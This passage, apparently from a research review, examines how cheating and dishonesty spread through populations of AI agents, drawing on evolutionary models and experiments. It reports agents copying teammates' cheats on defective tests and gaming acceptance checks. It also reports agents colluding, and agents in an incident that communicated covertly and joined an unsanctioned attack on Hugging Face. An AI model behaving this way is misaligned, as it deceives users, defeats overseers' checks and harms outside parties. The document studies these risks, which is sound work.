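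The rule requires a large group and very weak selection, with Nβ much smaller than 1, so it doesn't apply to ten agents with β = 1. It also depends on how copiers respond to small payoff differences. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) shows that it holds for any pairwise copying rule in which agents with equal payoffs sometimes copy each other and a slightly larger payoff difference slightly changes the chance of copying. It can fail if copiers barely react to small differences, as when the chance of copying depends on the cube of the difference. An operator that ignores a rival's lead until the lead is large would behave somewhat like this.

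### When many agents behave like a few

Drift can matter even in a market with thousands of agents, because its strength depends on how many agents the others copy. Population geneticists measure this with the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would drift at the same rate. In the idealised population, each member copies one randomly chosen member of the previous generation.

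One way to calculate the speed of drift is from how often two copiers pick the same role model. In an idealised population of 1,000, where every agent is equally likely to be copied, this happens once in 1,000 pairs. If 50 of the 1,000 agents attract 80% of the copying, it happens about once in 78 pairs, so the population drifts as fast as an idealised one of 78. Copying on the trading platforms in the last section was similarly concentrated.

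Deffner and colleagues show that when only R members of a population can serve as role models and the others copy them at random, the effective size is R, however many copiers there are. If 5,000 firms take their prompts from ten agents in each round, random changes in the mix of prompts are about as large as they would be among ten agents. The effective size is also smaller than the head count in networks where a few members have most of the connections. It can be larger in networks made up mostly of tight local clusters, because clusters preserve rare variants that would otherwise disappear.

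Past losses in a population can also increase the role of chance. In Deffner and colleagues' example, a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten members ten generations earlier has an effective size of about 92. Something similar could happen if a skill marketplace deleted most of its files after a security scare and then filled up again with copies of the remaining files. A dishonest skill that happened to remain could become common without having any advantage.

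If payoffs are equal, a tactic's chance of taking over equals its starting share even when the effective size is low, so a prompt that one agent in 5,000 uses has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The danger is greater when a tactic enters something that many agents already use, such as a shared template. Suppose the 5,000 agents are split equally among ten templates, whose maintainers copy ideas from each other by the pairwise comparison rule. A tactic with a lower payoff that enters one template has the same 6.1% chance of taking over as in a group of ten, and if it succeeds, it reaches all 5,000 agents.

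A shared base model has a similar effect. If the tendency to overstate comes mainly from the model, agents with the same model will change together when its developer changes it. If four developers adopt training methods from each other, a tactic with βΔ = −0.1 that appears in one developer's model has a 21% chance of reaching all four. Agents on the same model can still have different prompts, so the effective size may be much larger for a tactic contained in a prompt than for one that comes from the model. Deffner and colleagues similarly argue that each trait in human culture has its own effective size, depending on how people pass it on.

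A vendor can also replace a template everywhere at once. If it sends a new prompt to all 5,000 agents overnight and the prompt makes them overstate, the whole market becomes dishonest. This is not drift, because no operator compared agents or chose whom to copy, so the fixation formula doesn't apply and having more agents gives no protection. The outcome depends on the vendor's decision and how well it tested the prompt. Usage records should show the difference, since a tactic's share rises and falls under drift as operators switch at different times, whereas a central update changes it everywhere on the same day.

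### Conventions in groups of language models

The best-known experiment on chance and consensus among language models is a naming game from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Each group usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its last five interactions, and its prompt did not mention a wider group.

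With ten letters to choose from, groups of all four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models needed about 15 rounds, and Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Nobody told the agents which letter to prefer, and different runs could end on different letters.

The researchers then gave agents only two letters to choose from, Q and M. Agents without any memory chose each about half the time, but groups mostly settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. It arises partly from how agents respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always kept a letter that had just matched and nearly always switched after a mismatch, whichever letter it was. But it responded differently to longer histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. By its third choice it picked M 56% of the time, and further interactions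 increased M's lead.

The experiment also tested how easily a group could lose its convention. After all the agents had settled on one letter, the researchers added committed agents that always played the other.

| Model | Runs ending on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
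| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

The thresholds run from 2% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The evidence of collective bias is weaker for Claude than for the other models, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. *Indirect tipping*, a later paper by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), reports similar asymmetries in other models. For one pair of words, committed agents making up 3% of a DeepSeek population could switch the convention one way, but switching it back took more than 63%.

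None of these agents lied, because no letter is more truthful than another. An agent gained from choosing M only when its partner also chose it, so the results are most relevant to markets with a tipping point. They suggest that tests of single agents may not predict which behaviour a group will settle on, and that a few agents that never change their choice can sometimes have a disproportionate influence. They don't show that groups of language models prefer dishonest conventions, or that a false promise would spread as easily as a letter.

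Unlike the lone dishonest agent in the fixation formula, a committed agent can't be converted to honesty. If one operator in a group of ten never revises its dishonest prompt, dishonesty cannot disappear but honesty can, so the whole group will eventually become dishonest. With βΔ = −0.1, this takes about 39 rounds on average. In a group of a hundred it takes tens of thousands, so a single operator of this kind is mainly a danger to small groups.

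Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the conventions were spontaneous. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents may therefore have reproduced what their training data contained about such games. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models assumed they were playing against one opponent. If agents had always repeated their first successful letter, the group would not have reached a shared convention, because different pairs start with different letters. They add that knowledge of the game does not explain why committed agents could overturn a settled convention.

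The reply is persuasive about collective bias and committed agents, although it cannot rule out some influence from training data. The dispute matters less for predicting how deployed agents will behave than for theories of human society. Deployed agents were trained on the same literature, and their conventions will affect customers whether or not the agents learned the pattern from it.

A later naming-game study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), examined how group size changes the role of luck. The researchers measured how models respond to every possible memory and used those responses to simulate much larger groups. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups ended on the favoured word in 63% of runs at the smallest of four sizes shown and in every run at the largest. The size at which the result became certain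 varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers expect similar size effects in deception and collusion, but they did not test either.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found the same pattern in GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". With eight agents, the winner varied from run to run, as results do in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game. With 800 agents, "Cat" always won. Tanaka attributes the variation to how agents learn from each other's outputs. An undecided agent still has to say one word, and the listener treats that word as evidence, so an arbitrary choice can spread. In Tanaka's model, drift is weaker when each message carries several samples of what the speaker might say, and stronger relative to a weak bias when listeners change their minds more after each message. By analogy, an operator that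 replaces its prompt after seeing one rival's result would make market outcomes depend more on chance than one that looks at many results and makes small changes.

A weak bias towards honesty or dishonesty should decide the outcome more reliably in a larger group, but the bias may also change with group size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, the agents' tendency to follow the majority stayed about the same or increased slightly, while their bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to get stuck on a bad opinion once most of their members held it.

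## Following peers regardless of payoff

Agents can copy a behaviour from their peers without knowing whether it succeeded. Suppose a firm's sales agents keep past bids in a shared folder that doesn't show which bids won. A new agent opens one that promises delivery in six weeks, though the work is scheduled to take ten. The bid may still influence the agent, because it offers reusable wording and suggests that nobody enforces the firm's rule against false promises. If most bids in the folder make the same promise, the agent may also conclude that such promises are normal.

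An experimenter can partly tell these influences apart. One example is enough to teach an agent a method, so further examples should add little. An agent that cheats because it thinks nobody enforces the rule should stop when it learns of a punishment. An agent's sense of what is normal depends on how many of its peers behave that way, so a single false promise among many honest bids should have little effect.

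### Conformist imitation and its tipping point

In a simple version of Boyd and Richerson's model of conformist imitation, every agent looks at three others, picked at random, and does what at least two of them do. If x is the dishonest share of a large population, the share after one round is

x′ = x³ + 3x²(1 − x).

The first term is the chance that all three are dishonest, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. Subtracting x gives the change in one round:

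x′ − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The dishonest share shrinks when fewer than half the agents are dishonest and grows when more than half are, so the tipping point is 50%. A share that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and 3% over five rounds, and one that starts at 60% rises to 97%. Payoffs don't appear in the formula, so the majority's behaviour takes over even if it earns less.

Real operators probably consider both earnings and numbers. In the bidding market with a detection rate of 0.1, copying by earnings alone takes lying from 1% of agents to 75%. Suppose instead that in each round half the agents follow the majority of three others, while the other half use the pairwise comparison rule with β = 1. A liar earns 1.5 − 2x more than an honest agent, so the dishonest share changes each round by

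½ · x(1 − x) · [(2x − 1) + tanh((1.5 − 2x)/2)].

The term in square brackets is zero when about 28% of agents lie. Below that share, lying dies out, even though a lone liar earns 1.5 more than its rivals. Above it, lying spreads past 75% until every agent lies. Each agent then earns 0.5. An agent that turned honest would earn 1, but honesty would be too rare to spread.

A weaker tendency to conform can be worse. If only 30% of agents follow the majority in each round, a few liars earn enough for lying to start spreading, and conformity then raises lying from 75% to 100%. Conformity protects an honest market only when it is strong enough to outweigh what the first liars earn.

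### The effect of one cheat

To test whether language-model agents follow majorities in this way, Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design, sample size and analysis in writing before collecting the data. Each coding problem included a defective test that agents could pass only by cheating. Vaid instructed agents to stop and explain why if they could not finish the task as specified.

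Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record of teammates' submissions was still empty and they had no example to follow. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 cheated.

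In later rounds, the record contained the teammates' actual submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of the record, because Vaid did not choose which teams would see a cheat. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems whatever the record shows, and teams working on those problems are also more likely to have a cheat in their record.

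Experiments with a planted record avoid this difficulty. Vaid varied how many accepted cheats the record contained, with 78 agents in each condition. All three models in the table are from OpenAI.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat had by far the largest effect, which is not how conformists behave. The difference was clearer in another experiment, where the record showed six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and did not label any submission as accepted or rejected. An agent that followed the majority would have ignored the cheater, and one that copied a teammate at random would have cheated about 17% of the time. But 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated.

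A tipping point would not protect an honest team of such agents, because one cheat is enough to start the spread. However, the agents could not pass the defective test by copying honest submissions, because correct code failed it. Honest bids do sometimes win in the bidding market, so a newcomer there might have more reason to follow the honest majority.

### Separating payoff from exposure

Acceptance is the closest thing to a payoff in these experiments, but agents did not copy only accepted cheats. Most copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, although less often than when it was marked as accepted. Vaid then replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that next saw one of these cheats in the record also cheated.

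Four conditions from three of the experiments give a rough idea of how much each influence contributed. All used gpt-5.6-luna.

| | No information about acceptance | Information that passing code is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat in view | 6% (4 of 68) | 44% (30 of 68) |
| A teammate's cheat in view | 64% (54 of 84) | 96% (81 of 84) |

Seeing the cheat raised the rate by 58 percentage points when agents had no information about acceptance and by 52 points when they had it. Information about acceptance raised the rate by 38 points when agents did not see the cheat and by 32 points when they did. Seeing the cheat had the larger effect in this comparison, though both effects were large. These figures are approximate because the conditions differed in other ways. For example, the agents in the upper right cell worked alone, and those in the lower right cell also saw a label on each submission.

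The labels are an imperfect measure of payoff for two reasons. Agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that a cheat passed, so they had some evidence that even a rejected cheat worked. An "accepted" label also suggests permission, not just success. In their written reasoning, agents often gave acceptance as their reason for copying, and one wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its behaviour.

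Vaid tested permission and payoff together by adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%. Since most agents still cheated after seeing evidence that the rule was enforced and the cheat was punished, neither the reward nor lax enforcement can explain most of the copying for this model.

The remaining explanation, which some evidence supports, is that agents learn a way to pass from seeing the cheat. When Vaid showed agents working alone the code for a successful cheat, with no author named, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Saying that the code came from a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference.

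After reading one sentence about acceptance, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents worked out a cheat on their own. The source of the example also mattered. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, although both kinds showed how to pass. All 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt. A teammate's example therefore seems to influence agents beyond showing them the method, though the last difference is small.

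Vaid also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with a probe, which is a measurement trained to recognise a particular idea in a model's internal activity. This probe was trained to detect statements that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 was the level for an agent working alone and 1 the level for an agent told that it could cheat, agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. The result still suggests that an example of cheating can register as permission even without a label.

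Some agents may have misunderstood the task, taking a teammate's accepted code as a sign that the test was right and the written problem was wrong. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, the share of agents that cheated fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1, from 61% to 32% for gpt-5.6-terra, and from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna. Telling gpt-4.1 agents that the record was just for information reduced the share only to 80%. An agent that misunderstood the task in this way would be breaking a rule without trying to fool anyone, but its user would still receive code that did the wrong thing.

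### New problems and new agents

Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. In one experiment, agents solved two problems in the same conversation. The record for the first problem either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, and the record for the second was always empty. On the second problem, 70% of the agents that had seen a cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others.

This carry-over cannot come from reusing a teammate's code, because the second problem was different. The agents may have learned a general method or concluded that cheating was acceptable. They may also have continued cheating because their own earlier cheating was still in the conversation. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

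The effect largely disappeared in a second experiment, where a new agent solved the next problem using only the first agent's notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%. An agent that runs for weeks in one conversation could therefore keep a habit that mostly wouldn't pass to a new agent through a short handover note. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would have a more lasting effect if it entered an agent's permanent memory or the next model's training data.

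### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code, leaving 191 live agents. In some networks the honest agents also posted warnings, a remedy that a later section covers.

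In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, with no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

Most of this cheating did not begin with the planted agent. It had only six neighbours, so at most 3% of the live agents could see its code in the first round, when 11% cheated. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed the defective test, while none cheated when the record was empty. Seeing honest work fail can apparently start cheating even without an example to copy, which may explain the rest of the first-round cheating. Because cheating began in many places and then passed between neighbours, the networks don't show how far it would have spread from a single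 agent.

Comparing the network layouts weakly tests whether agents needed to see several peers cheat before copying them. In a clustered network, an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so two agents that cheat often have neighbours in common. This would help cheating spread if agents needed several examples. The links between distant agents in a random network would help more if one example were enough, because they carry cheating to new parts of the network. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. This is consistent with agents needing only one example, but Vaid warns that the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the layouts.

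None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, although those networks also had a planted cheater. Some difference between the problems mattered more than the presence of a bad example. The network experiment used only two problems, so the 30% is a poor guide to how far cheating would spread on other tasks.

### Differences between models

Seeing an accepted cheat raised cheating in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, and in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Combining ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, Vaid estimates that it multiplied the odds of cheating by 119. The odds are the number of agents that cheat divided by the number that don't. For a model that cheats 7% of the time when working alone, this would raise the rate to about 90%.

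Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see that a cheat had been accepted, it reported the defective test in all 84 cases. Because it had noticed the defect, its refusal to cheat probably was not due to a lack of skill.

Not all Claude models resist bad examples. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Which model copies more may depend on the task as well as the model version. In a market where agents run different models, the effect of an example will depend on which models read it. A model that always reports the fault would not pass a cheat on, though the cheat could still reach other agents through the shared record.

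### How far the results apply

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how agents respond to a cheat than of how often one appears. Cheats can also spread when no one plants them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread through their shared library in 27 minutes.

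Every task was a programming problem with one defective test. An agent had to either break the rule or fail, and it could check immediately whether a cheat passed. A sales agent considering overpromising has other ways to win a contract and may wait weeks for the result. A false promise also misleads a particular client, which a model may be less willing to do than cheat on a defective test. Examples probably influence sales agents too, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

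The number of agents makes the evidence look broader than it is. About 80% of them ran gpt-5.6-luna, and in experiments with several rounds, Vaid counted each agent once per round. The 12 networks account for 9,167 of the 20,111 agents counted. Agents in the same network influence each other, so they provide less information than the same number of separate trials.

Vaid is also the study's only author, and plans to release the data and code when a journal publishes the study. Until then, other researchers cannot check individual decisions, such as which submissions counted as cheats. Software flagged suspicious code, and language models then confirmed or rejected each flag without being told which condition the agent was in. The preregistration makes it less likely that Vaid chose the analysis to suit the results. The central finding also appears in several separate experiments, so it probably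 doesn't depend on a few doubtful classifications.

### A test that found no copying

*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a very different result from a small experiment in December 2026. Mawer ran Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 200 times on a small program that adds sales tax to a price. Two tests implied a tax rate of 15%, but a third expected 116 for a price of 100, so no single rate could satisfy all three. Without changing the tests, an agent could pass all three only by writing a special case for that one price.

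In 80 of the 200 runs, the program already contained a similar special case for another price, with a comment saying that a reviewer had approved it. Each run started from a fresh copy, and Mawer judged the final code and test files, ignoring what the agent said it had done. The agent did not add a special case in any run or remove the existing one.

Eighty runs are enough to rule out frequent copying in this setting. If agents copied the old cheat 4% of the time, the chance of seeing no copies in 80 runs would be only about 4%. The test is far too narrow to rule out frequent copying among coding agents in general.

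The results most likely differ because of the choice of model. Mawer used two Anthropic models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the one Anthropic model in Vaid's study never cheated either. Running gpt-5.6-luna on Mawer's program would show whether the setting also matters.

The differences between the examples may well matter. Vaid's agents saw a teammate's solution to the problem they were working on, including code that passed the defective test. In Mawer's program, the old special case dealt with a different price, so an agent would have had to recognise the trick and adapt it. An agent might also read a line in existing code as history, whereas a list of teammates' recent submissions more obviously shows what the team is doing now.

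Mawer concludes that the contagion comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from its code. The finding that 33% of agents cheated with an empty record supports the claim about rules. But Mawer goes too far in ruling out the code, since 64% of Vaid's agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance.

No run removed the old special case, which also matters for the spread of cheating. An agent can resist a bad example and still leave it in the code for others to find. The example will still be there if the operator later switches to a model that copies more readily, or if another firm reuses the code.

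### Peer example and organised cooperation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks began to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group learn how to cheat the evaluation, and they tended to want to help their peers. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes one agent that justified continuing because its peers were doing the same. Yet this was partly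 organised cooperation, because the agents shared a goal and some assigned work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine with assignments that originated with a single coordinator. Carrying out an assignment is following a request, not imitating peers. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under the direction of other agents made them readier to defer. Anderson also notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary agents would follow a bad example.

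## Experiments that select and copy strategies over generations

The coding agents in the last section copied teammates within a single job. In a market, copying also happens over a longer period, as operators replace agents that earn too little with versions of agents that earn more. Several experiments have reproduced this process with language models, but most measure cooperation rather than truthfulness. Those that count false claims leave out part of the process.

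### Generosity in the donor game

In Vallinder and Hughes's 2024 donor game, twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in pairs. In each round, one agent gives the other any share of what it has, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor. The only selfish reason to give is that later donors will see what an agent gave and may reward it. The average agent ends with 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

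The six agents with the most wealth at the end then survive, and six newcomers replace the rest. Each newcomer reads the survivors' strategies and scores and is told to modify this advice into its own one-sentence strategy. Each run lasted ten generations, and each of three models had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents built up cooperation in three of their five runs. GPT-4o agents became less generous in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made gains in several runs, but those gains later collapsed. In the sample strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print, the opening gift falls from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth for GPT-4o, and rises from 40% to 62% for Claude.

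The success of the Claude runs may have depended on how generous the first generation was. Its average donation was 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation fails below a threshold of initial generosity, much like the tipping points described earlier. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if the starting level made no difference, the two failures would have the two lowest starting donations one time in ten.

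Selection may not have caused all of the change in generosity. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers often gave less. This would happen if Claude made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them and GPT-4o made them less generous. Vallinder and Hughes call this evidence anecdotal, because how much an agent gives also depends on how its partners have behaved. To isolate any rewriting bias, they would have to test old and new strategies against the same fixed set of partners.

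These results don't measure honesty, because donors see accurate records of past gifts and agents cannot send messages, so nobody can lie about what they gave. Cooperation and honesty can also conflict, as when agents for rival firms cooperate to fix prices and hide this from customers. The models are two years old, and the difference between Claude and GPT-4o is a poor guide to how their successors would play.

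### Separating selection from rewriting

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added the control that the donor game lacked. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents answered one arithmetic problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. The agents all ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each started with a balance of 1,000 and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

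One market charged agents 500 for each wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for wrong answers but 1 for each token of output. Each bankrupt agent was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. The rewriting model was instructed only to vary the prompt, and neither it nor the agents had information about how the market paid.

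To break even, an agent had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and use no more than 100 tokens in the second. The average agent initially lost a little over 200 per round in either market, enough to bankrupt it within five rounds, so selection was strong from the beginning.

In a third condition, no agent earned or paid anything. The researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts, so any steady change would come from rewriting. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

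| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise to 67% under random replacement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, it affects which market appears to have changed accuracy more. Compared with the starting level, the market that punished errors had the larger effect, raising accuracy by 57 percentage points, while the market that charged for tokens lowered it by 27. Charging for tokens had the larger effect when compared with random replacement, lowering accuracy by 57 points, while punishing errors raised it by 27.

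Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Sonnet 4.6 needs to write out its working to get such problems right, but prompts that suppressed the working saved money. By the final rounds, prompts in this market included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Pilgrim and colleagues describe accuracy and token use as correlated traits, meaning that selection for one also changes the other. The correlation was 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the experiment.

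Honesty could decline in the same way. If short sales pitches won more contracts, and shortening a pitch usually removed its caveats, copying the winners would make pitches more misleading even if no client preferred a false claim. But Pilgrim and colleagues scored only whether answers were right and did not measure deception. Their experiment had no customers who could have been misled by taking a silent calculator's answer for a worked-out result.

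A false promise could also take over a market without earning anything, if the agent whose prompt contains it succeeds for other reasons. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all twenty final agents descended from a single founding agent, which never happened when replacement was random. Anything else in that founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity, unless rewriting removed it.

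### Populations of written strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma before play began. The models were instructed to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The researchers had the strategies turned into computer programs and checked them. In each round, two cooperating players earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned nothing.

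Twelve players, four of each attitude, played 1,000-round matches against each other. One player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, then replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of itself. The copy inherited the player's attitude but not a fixed strategy, because players drew a new strategy matching their attitude for every match. The process continued until all twelve had the same attitude, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each model and prompt style.

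Aggression took over in only 4% to 19% of the runs. If attitude made no difference to earnings, it would have taken over in a third, its starting share. The payoffs of ChatGPT-4o's strategies under the standard prompt help to explain this. An aggressive player earned 2.09 points per round against a cooperative one, which earned 1.55, while two cooperative players earned 3.00 each. Aggressive players therefore usually beat cooperative opponents, but copying depended on total earnings, which favored cooperation. If players had instead copied whoever beat their opponent, aggression would have had the advantage. An operator who judges sales agents by how often they beat a rival bidder would give aggressive agents the same advantage.

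Aggression did better when the experimenters added noise, a 10% chance that each move would be switched, and took over in 15% to 37% of runs. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because a player who suffers a defection can no longer be sure that it was deliberate. A client can't be sure that a late delivery was deliberate either. But noise also reduced the differences in earnings between attitudes, which by itself would make chance more important. All six results moved closer to one third, as they would if chance mattered more, so the experiment doesn't show how much of aggression's improvement came from being hidden.

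Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and found similar results. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* reports 500 runs per condition with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and two Gemini models. When the strategies started in equal shares and there was no noise, cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutrality was the most common in the other two. Aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs.

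Zúñiga Bolívar also started populations with eight aggressive players out of twelve. By chance alone, aggression would take over in 67% of runs. With noise, it took over in as many as 77% of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the Gemini models exceeded chance. No model did so without noise.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, by some of the same researchers as the 2025 experiment, reported a result much less favourable to cooperation. It simulated 512 users who copied each other's choice of model and attitude (selfish or collective) by the pairwise comparison rule. Strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini played three games in groups of 4 or 64. After 2,000 generations, between 81% and 91% of users had selfish agents in groups of 64, depending on the game, compared with between 44% and 82% in groups of 4.

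Selection was not especially strong in these simulations. The researchers scaled payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and set β to 1, so even a user with the worst possible result would copy one with the best only 73% of the time. Over many generations, this was enough to make selfishness dominant in large groups.

Group size changes how much an agent loses by cooperating. In one of the games, each unit that an agent contributes becomes two units, which the whole group shares equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a unit in a group of 64. The researchers say group size also matters because a small group is more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents, which then do well enough for other users to copy them.

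The two lines of research also differ in whether an agent can respond to the specific agent that wronged it. In a repeated game between two players, a cooperative strategy can defect against a defector until the defector changes its behaviour. In the group games, agents saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round, so they could not single out the selfish ones. This difference probably explains much of the contrast in results, though the experiments also differ in population size and copying rule, and Zúñiga Bolívar treats the question as open. The comparable difference for honesty is between a market where clients know which agent misled them and one where they notice only that promises in general have become less reliable.

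### Collusion after early success

The users in those simulations could switch attitude, but the strategies did not react to other agents' earnings. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested agents that do react to them. Eight agents running Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude, and then saw what every agent had chosen and earned. The colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. The capital of agents that stayed out did not change.

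When success needed only two or four colluders, collusion spread from round to round. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged agents, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. In one game that needed four colluders, the number of agents colluding rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some agents that joined late mentioned the earlier number of colluders in their reasoning.

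Training against collusion reduced it at first. In the version that needed four colluders, the initial rate fell from 76.8% to 57.1% with one training method and to 35.7% with another, but the rates rose again in later rounds. The samples appear to be small, since these percentages correspond to 43, 32 and 20 agents out of 56, or eight agents in each of seven versions of the game.

Han and colleagues interpret the spread as imitation, but an agent that calculated its best move would behave in much the same way, because once five agents have colluded successfully, joining them is likely to raise an agent's earnings. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by showing agents a peer's success that had no bearing on their own prospects. The study also did not replace poor earners, and its agents could collude without saying anything false.

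### Whether deception is evolutionarily stable

Ying and colleagues did measure false claims, in the bidding arena described at the start, and concluded that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, this means that when nearly everyone in a population uses the strategy, the few who use any alternative do worse than the rest. Lying met that condition in the repair market, but not in the bidding market.

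The main experiment compared six models, including the Qwen agent described earlier, before and after one revision of their instructions. The experiment neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
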